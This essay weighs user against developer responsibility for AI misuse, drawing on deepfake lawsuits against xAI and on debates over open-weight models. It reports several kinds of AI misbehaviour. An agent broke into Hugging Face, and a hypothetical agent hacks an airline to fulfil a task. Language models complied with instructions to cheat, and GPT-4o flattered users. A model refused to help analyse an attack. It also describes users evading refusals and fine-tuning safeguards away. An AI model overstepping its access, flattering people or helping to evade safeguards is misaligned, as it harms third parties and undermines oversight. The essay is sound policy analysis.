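# User Responsibility for AI Misuse and the Case for Less Restricted Open Models

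## The question and the terms it needs

When someone uses an artificial intelligence (AI) model to harm another person, responsibility could fall on the user, the company that built the model, or both. The question of who should be held responsible is hardest for models that anyone can download and alter, because the company cannot see what people do with them afterwards. Some people conclude that the user should be held responsible, and that these models should be freely available with few built-in restrictions. Others think a company should take more care before releasing a model it will no longer control.

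In July 2026 a Wyoming woman in her twenties, Jane Doe 4 in the court papers, joined a class action in a federal court in California. Her lawyers allege that her stepfather used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photograph of her at about age 11. Her lawyer says police told her that he picked Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other models. xAI sent one tip about her to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the body to which US internet companies must report such material. Her lawyers say that the tip contained none of the generated images and no internet address for the man, and that xAI did not supply the address when officials asked. Investigators eventually found and charged him, and he died by suicide two days later. xAI did not respond to requests for comment. This account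 comes from Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026).

The stepfather could have prevented this by not doing it. xAI could perhaps have prevented a good deal of it, if the plaintiffs are right that every Grok image comes from the company's own servers. Jane Doe 4 could not have prevented any of it. Who should pay is less clear. The stepfather is dead, and his estate may hold very little. xAI has money, but it did not choose the photograph or write the prompts.

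xAI has put its own view to a court. On 14 July 2026 it sued one of its users, a 67-year-old South Carolina man, for breaking its terms of service, in what Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) described as one of the first suits of its kind. The company alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts over some ten weeks and asked Grok to sexualise them; Grok turned down some of his prompts, xAI says in the complaint, which Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* summarised. He got past the safeguards, in xAI's account, with what Quartz (2026) quoted as "misleading prompts". On that telling the wrongdoer is the user and the company is another party he deceived. Yet xAI is defending itself in several other courts against people who say that it must answer for what Grok makes, as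 The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* pointed out.

### Open, closed and less restricted

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numerical parameters that determine what output it gives for a given input. A model often has billions of them. The developer, meaning whoever trains the model and releases it or offers access to it, can keep the weights private or publish them. With a closed model, users send requests to a service the developer controls and receive only the answers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machine and change them.

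Changing them usually means fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples chosen to alter its behaviour. People may fine-tune a model so that it drafts contracts, handles a minority language, or stops refusing requests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), prepared with guidance from over 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to AI models, from closed to open. At the closed end are models that nobody outside the company can use, then models that people reach through an app, then models that other firms' software can call over a programming interface (an API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API while the weights stay on the developer's machines. At the open end, some developers publish their training code and data as well as the weights. Most do not, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than the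 common "open source". Meta, for instance, publishes the weights of its Llama models but attaches licence conditions and withholds the training code.

Open-weight models are no longer far behind closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that in July 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Some need specialised hardware, and others run on a personal device.

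The big practical difference between open-weight and closed models is that nobody can take back an open-weight release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outsiders found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but copies that people have already saved stay in use.

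A model's openness depends on who holds its weights and is separate from how much it refuses. A less restricted model refuses few requests, either because its developer built it that way or because someone removed the refusals, and it can be open or closed. Grok is closed, and xAI advertised the first version in 2023 as willing to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Google's and OpenAI's chatbots are also closed, but in tests by NPR, carried by Michigan Public, both refused to edit a photograph of a woman to put her in a bikini.

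Open models vary in the same way. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, said in 2022 that it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2, an open-weight model. Users complained of censorship. Researchers later found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. The plaintiffs' lawyers, who have added Stability AI to the class action, say the company dropped the protection to win users back. Stability AI says it is "categorically wrong" to suggest that safety is not a top priority.

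But the two properties affect each other. The developer of a closed model controls how restricted it is, except when users trick the model. An open model starts with the restrictions its developer gave it, but people who have a copy can change them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

### Safeguards, and which of them need control of access

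Safeguards are measures against harmful use. Some are built into the model's weights, and others into the service through which people use the model. Only the first kind is included when someone downloads the model.

| Safeguard | How it works | Does it need control of access? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The developer leaves out material that teaches a dangerous skill, such as some virology papers | No |
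| Trained refusals | People rate the model's answers, and training on those ratings teaches it to decline some requests | No, though anyone who holds the weights can try to train the refusals away |
| Input and output filters | Separate software checks the request before the model receives it, and the result before the user does | Yes; whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Monitoring | Staff or software look for signs of harmful use across many requests | Yes |
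| Account bans and identity checks | The service shuts a user out, or finds out who the user is first | Yes |
| Use policies | Terms of service or a licence forbid certain uses | Not to write one, but mostly yes to enforce it |
| Repair and withdrawal | The developer patches the model or takes it offline | Yes |

The developer of a closed model can use every measure in the table at once, and large developers generally combine several. The original complaint against xAI, *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos and colleagues, 2026), lists most of these measures as the industry standard for image generators and accuses xAI of going without the guardrails that nearly all its competitors adopted. A developer that publishes weights can rely only on what training put into them, and how well that lasts is an empirical question.

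Open-weight models can still have outer safeguards, however. Many people use them through a website or an app, and the company that runs the service can filter, monitor and ban just as xAI can, though the developer can no longer make it do so. When a person runs the model at home, only that person can watch what it does.

### From the developer to the victim

Several parties can stand between a model's developer and the person who gets hurt. A host stores the weights for others to download, as Hugging Face does, or runs the model on its servers for a fee. A modifier fine-tunes the model or removes something from it. A deployer builds a product on the model and offers it to others. The user gives the model its task and decides what to do with the result. The third party is the person harmed by the result, who may never have used the model. One person can fill several of these roles. For example,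 a hobbyist who downloads a model, retrains it and runs it alone is modifier, deployer and user.

The case of the first three plaintiffs in the class action, teenagers from Tennessee, shows how hard the chain can be to trace. The user, whom one of them knew and trusted, made the images with an app on his phone and traded them in group chats with strangers. In March 2026 the teenagers' lawyers alleged that the app ran on Grok and that xAI sold access to the app's maker, which acted as a middleman. In the July version they alleged that the app relied on Stability AI's tools. The harm to the girls is the same on either account, but the developer's position is very different. If the app called Grok, each request went through xAI's servers, where xAI could have blocked it. If the app's maker had its own copy of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI would probably not have seen the requests. A modifier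 may also have altered the model before the app's maker used it. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that the plaintiffs allege altered versions of Stability AI's models are now used in many "nudify" apps.

Casper and colleagues note that longer chains make it harder to say who is accountable, particularly when the links are in different countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

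Developers and users can divide responsibility between themselves by contract, as terms of service do, but a victim who is not a party to the contract has not agreed to its terms. Ashley St. Clair, who sued xAI over images that Grok made of her, told Fortune (2026) that the company's terms could not apply because her complaint was about what others had made of her, not her own use of the platform. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a separate class action that raises the same issue. xAI wants to move that case to Texas and argues that three of the four plaintiffs accepted its terms by clicking "Got it" and continuing to use X, Musk's social network. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok on pictures of her as a child, and nobody claims that she uses X.

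### Three senses of responsibility

People who argue over whether "the user is responsible" often mean different things by it. They may mean that the user is morally to blame for the harm, that the user is liable (has a legal duty to pay for it), or that the user has a practical duty to prevent it.

A company can be held liable without reducing the user's blame. If a court orders xAI to compensate Jane Doe 4, what her stepfather did is no less terrible. The plaintiffs also plead strict liability, a rule under which the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it took reasonable care, so a company could have to pay without proof that it behaved badly. A user may also be wholly to blame but pay nothing because he has no money or is never found.

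The duty to prevent can be assigned separately from both. US internet companies must report suspected child abuse material to the national center, whether or not they did anything wrong, because they are well placed to notice it. That duty can be weak in practice. The center wrote in March 2026 that many companies' reports lack details that police need, because the law did not require those details. According to the plaintiffs' law firm Lieff Cabraser, the center found that police could not act on 90 per cent of xAI's reports. A developer that releases open weights gives up most of its power to prevent harm after release, but the claim against Stability AI is that it should pay anyway for choices it made before release.

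Criminal guilt is separate from civil liability. The man xAI is suing also faces criminal charges in South Carolina, as Maruf reported for CNN, and the state can punish him if a court convicts him. xAI's claim concerns his contract with the company, and the people in the photographs would have to bring their own claims.

### Misuse, malfunction and acts that nobody asked for

Misuse is harm that a user intends or knowingly risks. A malfunction is a fault in which the system fails or does something its makers didn't intend. Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws much the same distinction. The GPT-4o update that encouraged self-harm was a malfunction, and OpenAI was the obvious party to fix it.

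AI agents complicate this. An agent is a model that can act by itself over many steps, for example by running programs or sending messages. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a cheaper flight, and the agent breaks into an airline's booking system to get one. This is not misuse, because the user intended no harm and may not have known that such a thing was possible. It is not quite an ordinary fault either, because the agent was pursuing the task it was given. Whoever sets up the agent decides whether to limit which files and systems it can reach, a precaution called "sandboxing". That may be the developer, a deployer or the user. An argument that users should be responsible for their choices does not settle who should be responsible in this case.

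Lawyers can also describe the same event as misuse or as a design defect. xAI says the South Carolina man misused Grok by lying to get around its safeguards. The class action plaintiffs say Grok has a design defect because it makes such images when asked. They could both be right, in which case a court has to divide the responsibility.

### The main positions

Some people think that whoever decides to do harm with a model should be held responsible, as with other tools. A related view is that the law should forbid and punish harmful uses but not restrict the models themselves. Some go further and want open models with few restrictions to flourish, because they value what users can do with them. Others say developers must share the responsibility, since they profit from their models and make choices that affect how much harm follows. Still others would leave most models unregulated and place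 duties on developers only once a model becomes dangerously capable. Hedlin opposes a ban on open-weight models and asks the US government to pay for safer ones.

Part of this disagreement is about values, and evidence will not settle that part. But the sides also expect different answers to four factual questions: whether safeguards last once the weights are public, whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, how much harm less restricted models enable beyond what people could already cause, and whether users can foresee, prevent and pay for the damage they cause.

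## The case that users should answer for what they do with AI

People who hold users responsible for AI misuse usually compare AI to ordinary tools. If someone stabs a neighbour, the police look for the attacker, and nobody sues the knife's manufacturer. On this view, someone who uses an AI model to make threats or abuse images should answer for that.

*Uncensored Models*, a May 2023 essay by Eric Hartford, is an early statement of the view that users should answer for what they do with AI. Hartford is a former Microsoft engineer who removes the refusals from open models and gives the results away. He uses "alignment" to mean the values and refusals that a model learns in training. Most open chat models at the time had learned theirs from ChatGPT, because their makers trained them on its answers, including its refusals. Hartford thought this gave them the outlook of American popular culture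 and a liberal political bias.

He gives four arguments for models without that layer. First, people's values differ. He says Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model, and even if there were one correct alignment, there is no reason it should be OpenAI's. Second, refusals block legitimate uses. A novelist may need a character who tortures and murders, some adults want erotic role play, and a curious person may wonder how a bomb works without planning to build one. Third, he argues from ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He expects the same of a model on his own machine as of his toaster, car, lighter and knife. Fourth, anyone who wants to add their own values to a model needs to start from one that does not already have someone else's.

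Hartford ends by warning users, "You are responsible for whatever you do with the output of these models", just as they are with a knife, a car or a lighter. The page for one of his later models, Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, makes the point more strongly, describing the model as "an extension of your will" and the user as the originator of everything the two produce.

He is less absolute than the slogans suggest, and thinks it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, such as how to make bombs or methamphetamine. He told 404 Media for its article *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* that he did not oppose alignment but wanted whoever runs a service to choose its alignment, so that Catholic community services and Planned Parenthood could each have their own AI.

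Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, defended a similar view in July 2026 in a letter to his readers, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. He wrote it after an OpenAI test agent broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face and a commercial model refused to help analyse the attack. Ng compares AI to a hammer. He argues that there is only so much anyone can do to make a hammer safe, and that whether it helps or harms depends more on how people use it than on how it was made. He would rather see effort go into responsible use than into "safe" models. But he also thinks models should refuse some requests, including requests for detailed directions to harm oneself or others and for clearly criminal acts.

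Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, a program that removes refusals from open-weight models. NPR interviewed him in May 2026 for a report that Michigan Public published as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. He compared AI models to search engines and said that criminals use them because they are tools. He seems to worry more about power than about blame. He said that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that will "lock in power structure forever". His argument about power could be right even if developers deserve some blame for misuse.

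Elon Musk has applied the user-responsibility view to a closed model. In January 2026, when Grok users were making large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, he wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" (Fortune, 2026). According to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*, he also argued that Grok acts only on users' prompts.

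### The argument in steps

None of these people sets the argument out formally, but it seems to rest on four claims:

- A tool has no intentions of its own.
- A free and informed choice by the user stands between the tool and the harm.
- Blame follows that choice.
- Adults should not lose a useful tool because other people misuse it.

The claims about intention, choice and blame support the conclusion that the user is to blame. The claim about other adults supports another, that developers should be free to offer models with few restrictions. Someone could accept either conclusion without the other.

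### The intervening agent

The idea that blame follows the last free choice has a long history in law, where it is called *novus actus interveniens*, or "new intervening act". When one person makes a harm possible and another deliberately brings it about, the law often treats the second person's choice as breaking the chain of causation between the first person and the harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that if a second person freely and knowingly exploits a situation that the first created, and the two are not working together, the first is normally not criminally responsible.

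The British case of *R v Kennedy* shows that this principle can apply even when someone dies. In 1996 Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin in a hostel and handed the syringe to another resident, Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered when a supplier in that position is guilty of manslaughter. It answered "never" where the person who died was a fully informed and responsible adult, according to WLR Daily's *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). The judges reasoned that the criminal law generally assumes free will and treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves, as reproduced in a legal blog's commentary, *Causing trouble* (2007). They quoted the jurist Glanville Williams, who said that urging a person to act may make the act much more likely, but does not cause it in the way that a stove causes a kettle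 to boil.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that Honoré also had a moral reason for the principle. A student who passes an exam may owe the success to a parent, a teacher, a doctor and whoever paid the fees. If everyone whose help was necessary had an equal claim to the result, the success would no longer be specially the student's, and the same reasoning applies to failures and crimes.

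But a later act breaks the chain only under certain conditions, and the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the usual ones in English and American law. The second person must act voluntarily, without coercion, and with serious fault, which usually means intending the harm. They must also be a responsible agent, which excludes people who are very young, insane or very drunk. Finally, the first person must not have given them their motive.

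Jane Doe 4's stepfather, as her lawyers describe him, seems to meet all of these. A careless user usually would not, because negligence is not enough, and a young child would not either. A harder case is a user whom the model has encouraged, which a hammer can't do. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that some models without refusals respond to a bomb plan with bubbly enthusiasm, and that he worries about the effect on people with no other social contact. If the encouragement gave the user a reason to act, a court would have to decide whether to attribute it to the developer.

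### Misuse that a developer can predict

Another person's free choice is a weaker excuse when it is exactly what the first person should have guarded against. A hotel clerk who gives a room key to anyone who asks can't escape criticism by pointing out that the thief chose to steal. Many lawyers therefore ask whether the harm was "within the risk", meaning the type of harm that the first person's conduct made more likely. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on AI, applies this to developers. It accepts that a user's malicious prompt can be a "superseding cause", one that displaces the earlier cause. But it argues that a developer who negligently built a tool so easy to exploit may still have contributed to the harm.

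A problem with this test is that its result depends on how one describes the risk. The older Stanford entry gives the example of someone who wrongly blocks a path, forcing a walker to go along a canal, where a passer-by throws him in. It is unclear whether the risk of being thrown in is different from the risk of falling in. Similarly, nearly every release of an image generator makes it more likely that someone will make abuse images, but no developer could predict that a particular man would make them of a particular girl.

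I think a sensible description lies between these, and depends on what the developer knew about how people were using its product.

 xAI knew a good deal. In its suit against the South Carolina man it cites 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the national center and at least 244 arrests in 2026, according to Deepfake Watch. The company offers these figures as proof that it polices its users, but they also show that it had every reason to expect more such users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the new year, some 23,000 of them of children. xAI had just introduced one-click editing of photographs.

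*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024), a philosophy paper, offers a useful test for anyone who denies that technology is neutral. They must show that the design itself gives good reason to expect effects of a certain kind. An app that undresses people in photographs easily meets that test, but a general-purpose text model that drafts letters and debugs code does not. Removing the model's refusals may or may not change that, depending on what people then do with it, which is hard to find out when they run it on their own machines.

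### Supplying the means

*Kennedy* protects suppliers of AI models less than it might seem to, because the decision depended on an unusual fact. Bosque harmed only himself, and injecting himself was not a crime, so Kennedy could not be an accomplice to one. When an AI user harms someone else, there is usually a crime to which a supplier could be an accomplice. Williams argued that accomplice liability had to be invented because, in law, helpers did not cause the crime. The intervening-agent principle therefore identifies the main offender but does not settle whether someone else wrongly helped.

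Few developers would be criminal accomplices. The law usually requires an accomplice to know what crime they are helping with and to intend to help, and a developer who publishes a model for millions of strangers rarely meets both conditions. Someone who advertises a model to fraudsters might meet them. Civil claims can reach further, because negligence does not require intent to help.

Moral responsibility may extend further still. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a paper about AI systems that hack, discusses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's proposal to hold everyone who causally contributed to a bad outcome fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. Other considerations can override this default. Taken literally, the proposal would include the firm that made the computer chips, so who is responsible in the end would depend mostly on the exceptions.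 The paper also mentions narrower grounds for blaming a model's maker, such as a lack of due care or deliberately optimising the model for harm. These are more plausible because each involves something the maker did wrong.

Anthropic already treats a user's choice as reducing its model's responsibility without removing it. *Avoiding harm*, part of its guidance for Claude models, rates direct harms as generally worse than those that occur through "the free actions of a third party". But it also compares Claude to a building contractor, who gives clients what they want within the safety codes that protect other people.

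### Is a model like a hammer?

Hartford published an attack on his own essay. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models* he asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to explain why he was wrong, because he expected it to be more civil than his human critics. The reply raised five objections:

- People can use an unrestricted model to harass others, spread falsehoods or incite violence.
- If every interest group deserves a model, that seems to include hate groups.
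- A compliant answer may still be inaccurate or harmful.
- The toaster comparison fails, because AI can affect the whole of society and needs some form of accountability.
- Filtering training data cannot settle what is really a social and legal question.

Hartford then asked GPT-4 to defend the essay. It answered that society should educate users and punish misuse, leave extremists to the police, and let users judge what is helpful. It added that restrictions could slow innovation, and that we let people drive even though some drive badly. Hartford saw merit in both sides but declared his own argument stronger and "of course, correct".

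The objection about hate groups is a good one against Hartford's appeal to plural values, since he sets no limit on which groups deserve a model. The objection to the toaster comparison is weaker as it stands, because cars have also changed the whole of society and we still blame drivers for how they use them.

A better objection is that a hammer supplies force, while a model can supply skill and labour. Someone with a hammer still has to know what to do with it, but someone who can't program can ask a model for a working program, and an agent may then run it for them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a "genius in everyone's pocket" would remove a barrier to mass harm, as Gizmodo reported. In that respect a model is more like a hired helper, who can refuse a job, than like a hammer.

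*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are more dishonest when they delegate a task to a machine. Participants privately saw die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit, only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. In another experiment, people wrote instructions for human and machine agents. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, although refusing cost them money, while the language models overwhelmingly complied.

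The stakes were a few cents and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current models or serious crimes. When people had to write out their instructions, they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. The vague dial seems to have made cheating easier, perhaps because people using it did not have to spell out the lie. Still, the experiments suggest that human helpers provide a check that a compliant machine does not.

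A malicious user is just as guilty when a model supplies the skill, as a man who hires a burglar is still to blame for the burglary. But supplying skill weakens the comparison between a developer and a hammer maker. Weidmann could reply that search engines and textbooks also supply skill, and that we need evidence to determine how much more a model supplies.

The comparison between a model and a tool also gets weaker as the model makes more of the decisions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to rate blame from 0 to 100 in stories about an AI that hacks bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 on average and the AI 47. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose to hack, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74. People seem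 to see a model as a tool mainly when the user decides how it should carry out the task.

### What adults are owed

The claim that adults should not lose a tool because others misuse it is strongest when the risk falls on the person who chooses to take it. Bosque risked his own life, but Jane Doe 4 made no such choice, and respect for autonomy has to include respect for hers. GPT-4's driving example supports the same conclusion, since nearly all adults may drive, but they need a licence and a car that meets safety standards.

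Even where no third party is at risk, the argument depends on the user being an informed adult of sound mind. The judges in *Kennedy* made exceptions for the young and the vulnerable, and a developer who publishes weights can't check whether a user is either. One of Hartford's models gave a warning and a hotline number when 404 Media asked it about suicide methods, but answered when the reporter insisted.

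Hartford's novelist has a real complaint, though. A refusal hinders the novelist and protects nobody if the request was only ever for a story. But the novelist can still use another model or change an open one. Hartford's ownership of his computer is a good reason to let him alter the copy he runs on it, but it does not oblige the developer to supply a copy that answers everything.

Under his engineering argument, some responsibility also moves to whoever runs the service, a party the knife comparison leaves out. If whoever runs a service should choose its alignment, then a company that offers the public an unrestricted model has to answer for that choice. The choice is entirely the user's only when they run the model themselves.

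### Blame that more than one person can bear

A company's liability does not necessarily reduce the user's. When several people wrongfully contribute to a single harm, courts commonly hold each of them liable for all of it.

People do trade the user's responsibility off against the developer's to some extent. In another of Carro and Lagnado's stories, a user orders an AI to hack bank accounts, and its developer had found in testing that it could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants blamed the user most, but they rated the developer as about equally a cause of the harm and better able to foresee it. Adding the developer to the story lowered their ratings of the user, though less when the user was malicious than when the user had only asked for money. This gives some support to the worry that blaming companies lets users off, but the effect is smaller for deliberate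 misuse, where it would matter most. These opinions about invented cases can't settle who is to blame, but they make it harder to claim that common sense blames only the user.

The argument shows that a user who deliberately does harm is to blame, usually more than anyone else, but not that the user alone is to blame. Hartford and Ng do not quite claim that either, since Hartford wants public chatbots to resist dangerous questions and Ng wants models to refuse clearly criminal requests. Somebody has to build those refusals, and if it can be wrong to leave them out, whoever leaves them out can share the blame for the harm that results.

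## The case for regulating uses instead of models

Refusals are useful only if models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that models usually can't, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. If they are right, refusals will miss much misuse however carefully developers build them, and lawmakers should pay more attention to what people do with AI than to the models themselves.

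### Why models miss so much misuse

Suppose a user asks a model for a friendly email telling a customer who has just bought running shoes that a discount on socks ends tonight. The user will add a link to the offer later. The email is marketing if the link leads to a real shop, but the same text becomes phishing, a fraud that tricks people into handing over money or passwords, if the link leads to a copy of the shop's page that collects card numbers.

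If the two requests are identical, the model can only write the email for both senders or refuse both. It could ask what the link is for, but a fraudster would lie. A developer who wants to be sure that a model never writes a phishing email therefore has to stop it from writing ordinary emails like this one, and honest shops lose a useful tool. Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny the danger. In their own small tests, language models used public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person.

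Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons. They say much of the information is already on the internet, and the hard parts are getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or catching the disease, and spreading the result. Most of the questions involved are about general biology. Disinformation is even harder to catch because it doesn't have to contain anything false. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that misleading but true posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did.

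Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong downstream, where attackers use what the model produced. An email scanner can check the link in a phishing email, which the model was never given, and it works just as well when a person wrote the email. Whoever runs a model can also review an account's past requests. A single request for a sales email is weak evidence of misuse, but hundreds of requests for emails to employees of the same bank might suggest phishing, especially after an attack on the bank. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

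So they don't think only users have duties. They also admit that downstream defences place a heavy burden on the rest of society. Now that anyone can fake a realistic video, for example, everyone has to learn new ways to tell whether a video is real. They say developers should morally bear some of this burden, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but that the law has no way to make them.

### Resilience

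Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, extend the argument from particular defences to society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, society cannot depend on keeping the models away from everyone who might misuse them, and has to get better at withstanding misuse and recovering from it. They call this resilience, describe it as the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want it to become central, with model alignment as one defence among several.

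Their case rests on a view of how technology changes society. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal without acting as independent agents. The 2026 essay adds that people and organisations will set the pace of change more than the models' abilities will. It argues that many AI chief executives overlook this, and that so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI down. It also criticises people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

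This slow pace could give defenders time to prepare. But the organisations that delay AI's benefits by being slow to adopt it are often the ones that have to install the defences. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need years to replace old software.

Resilience also needs funding. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience". A developer's profits can fund downstream defences in this way, but the commitment is voluntary, and other developers have no duty to match it.

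### When a model can tell

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are wrong however they are used, so a model doesn't need context to refuse to make them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should train models to refuse. They also listed nonconsensual intimate images of adults as an exception, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think a blanket refusal to make nude images can be worthwhile, because users lose much less than they would if a model refused to write emails.

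In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that the title of their essay claims too much. He agrees with many of its points, but thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it. He thinks it takes skill to decide which, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful.

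The correction about intimate images suggests a way to decide when a model should refuse. Suppose the model can't tell the harmful requests of some type from the innocent ones. Let *p* be the share that are harmful, *H* the harm prevented by refusing a harmful one, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing an innocent one. Refusing them all is worthwhile only if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If one sales email in 10,000 is a fraud, the harm prevented per fraud must be more than 9,999 times the benefit lost per honest email. It almost certainly isn't, since a fraudster can write the email himself.

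Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about phishing, most disinformation and students who cheat on homework. O'Keefe is right about abuse images of children, because refusing to make them blocks no legitimate requests. He is probably also right about undressing people in photographs, because harmful requests are common and the lost benefit is small. Each view is right about part of biology. Refusing every question about growing cells would stop a lot of medical research, but few people need instructions for making a particular virus spread more easily, and the harm could be enormous. People who disagree about biology often disagree about *H*, which is how much a model's help adds.

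AI agents somewhat weaken the argument from context. The 2024 essay was mainly about models that write text for a person to use. If a user asks an agent to build the fake shop, find the customers and send the emails, the agent has the facts that a model asked only to write the emails lacked. A careful criminal can split the job between several accounts so that no single agent has the whole plan, but that takes more effort. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) comes close to O'Keefe's position. It divides controls into those on training data, on the model itself and on the system around it, and recommends combining them because each fails in its own way when used alone.

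### Howard's argument against licensing

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded an organisation that teaches people to build AI, used a similar argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was opposing the rules proposed in a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, and in a draft of the European Union's AI Act. Both would have set standards for developing powerful general-purpose models, and the white paper also discussed licences for their developers.

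Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer, a pen or an AI model, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore have to keep the full models from the public and allow only narrow services such as ChatGPT. But people inside the companies will still have the full models. If AI becomes very powerful, Howard argues, these people will have power over everyone else, possibly including governments. Others will then try to steal the models or train their own, which he estimated would cost about $100 million. To stop them, governments might have to monitor personal computers, since people can link ordinary machines over the internet to train a model together.

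He thinks licensing would make this worse. A new company would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing ones, and the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. He would instead regulate high-risk applications, such as those in medicine, and hold the people who run them liable. He would also make organisations disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would secure equipment such as machines that print DNA.

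The argument about power is Howard's best. It applies even if the licensing board is honest, because licensing the most capable models limits who can have them. It is weaker against lighter duties, such as testing a model and publishing the results, which a company can meet without anyone's permission.

Howard is less convincing when he says that models are only mathematical functions and that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". Governments regulate laboratories that keep dangerous viruses, even though a virus in a freezer harms nobody until it gets out. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a test, not at a customer's request. Howard could reply that testing is a use, but then a law on uses would also cover much of what developers do before release.

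Howard returned to liability in an April 2024 comment (quoted in Willison, 2024) on SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models. He wrote that the creator of a model, like the developer of a web browser or a calculator, cannot prevent every harmful use. If creators of general tools were liable for those uses anyway, he argued, only big businesses "with well funded legal teams" could afford to make them.

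The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed in August 2024 required less than this suggests. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and few start-ups could have afforded a model it covered. Developers of covered models had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage, but they did not have to guarantee that nobody would misuse the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. One of his objections, close to Howard's, was that it selected models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

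### The investor's case

Perault (2025) argues for regulating uses in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm. He says governments have long regulated how people use technology, not how companies make it. For example, they left the internet's basic protocols alone and held people and businesses accountable for how they used them. He argues that rules on building models would hurt start-ups most, because large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance. With fewer developers, consumers would have fewer products to choose from.

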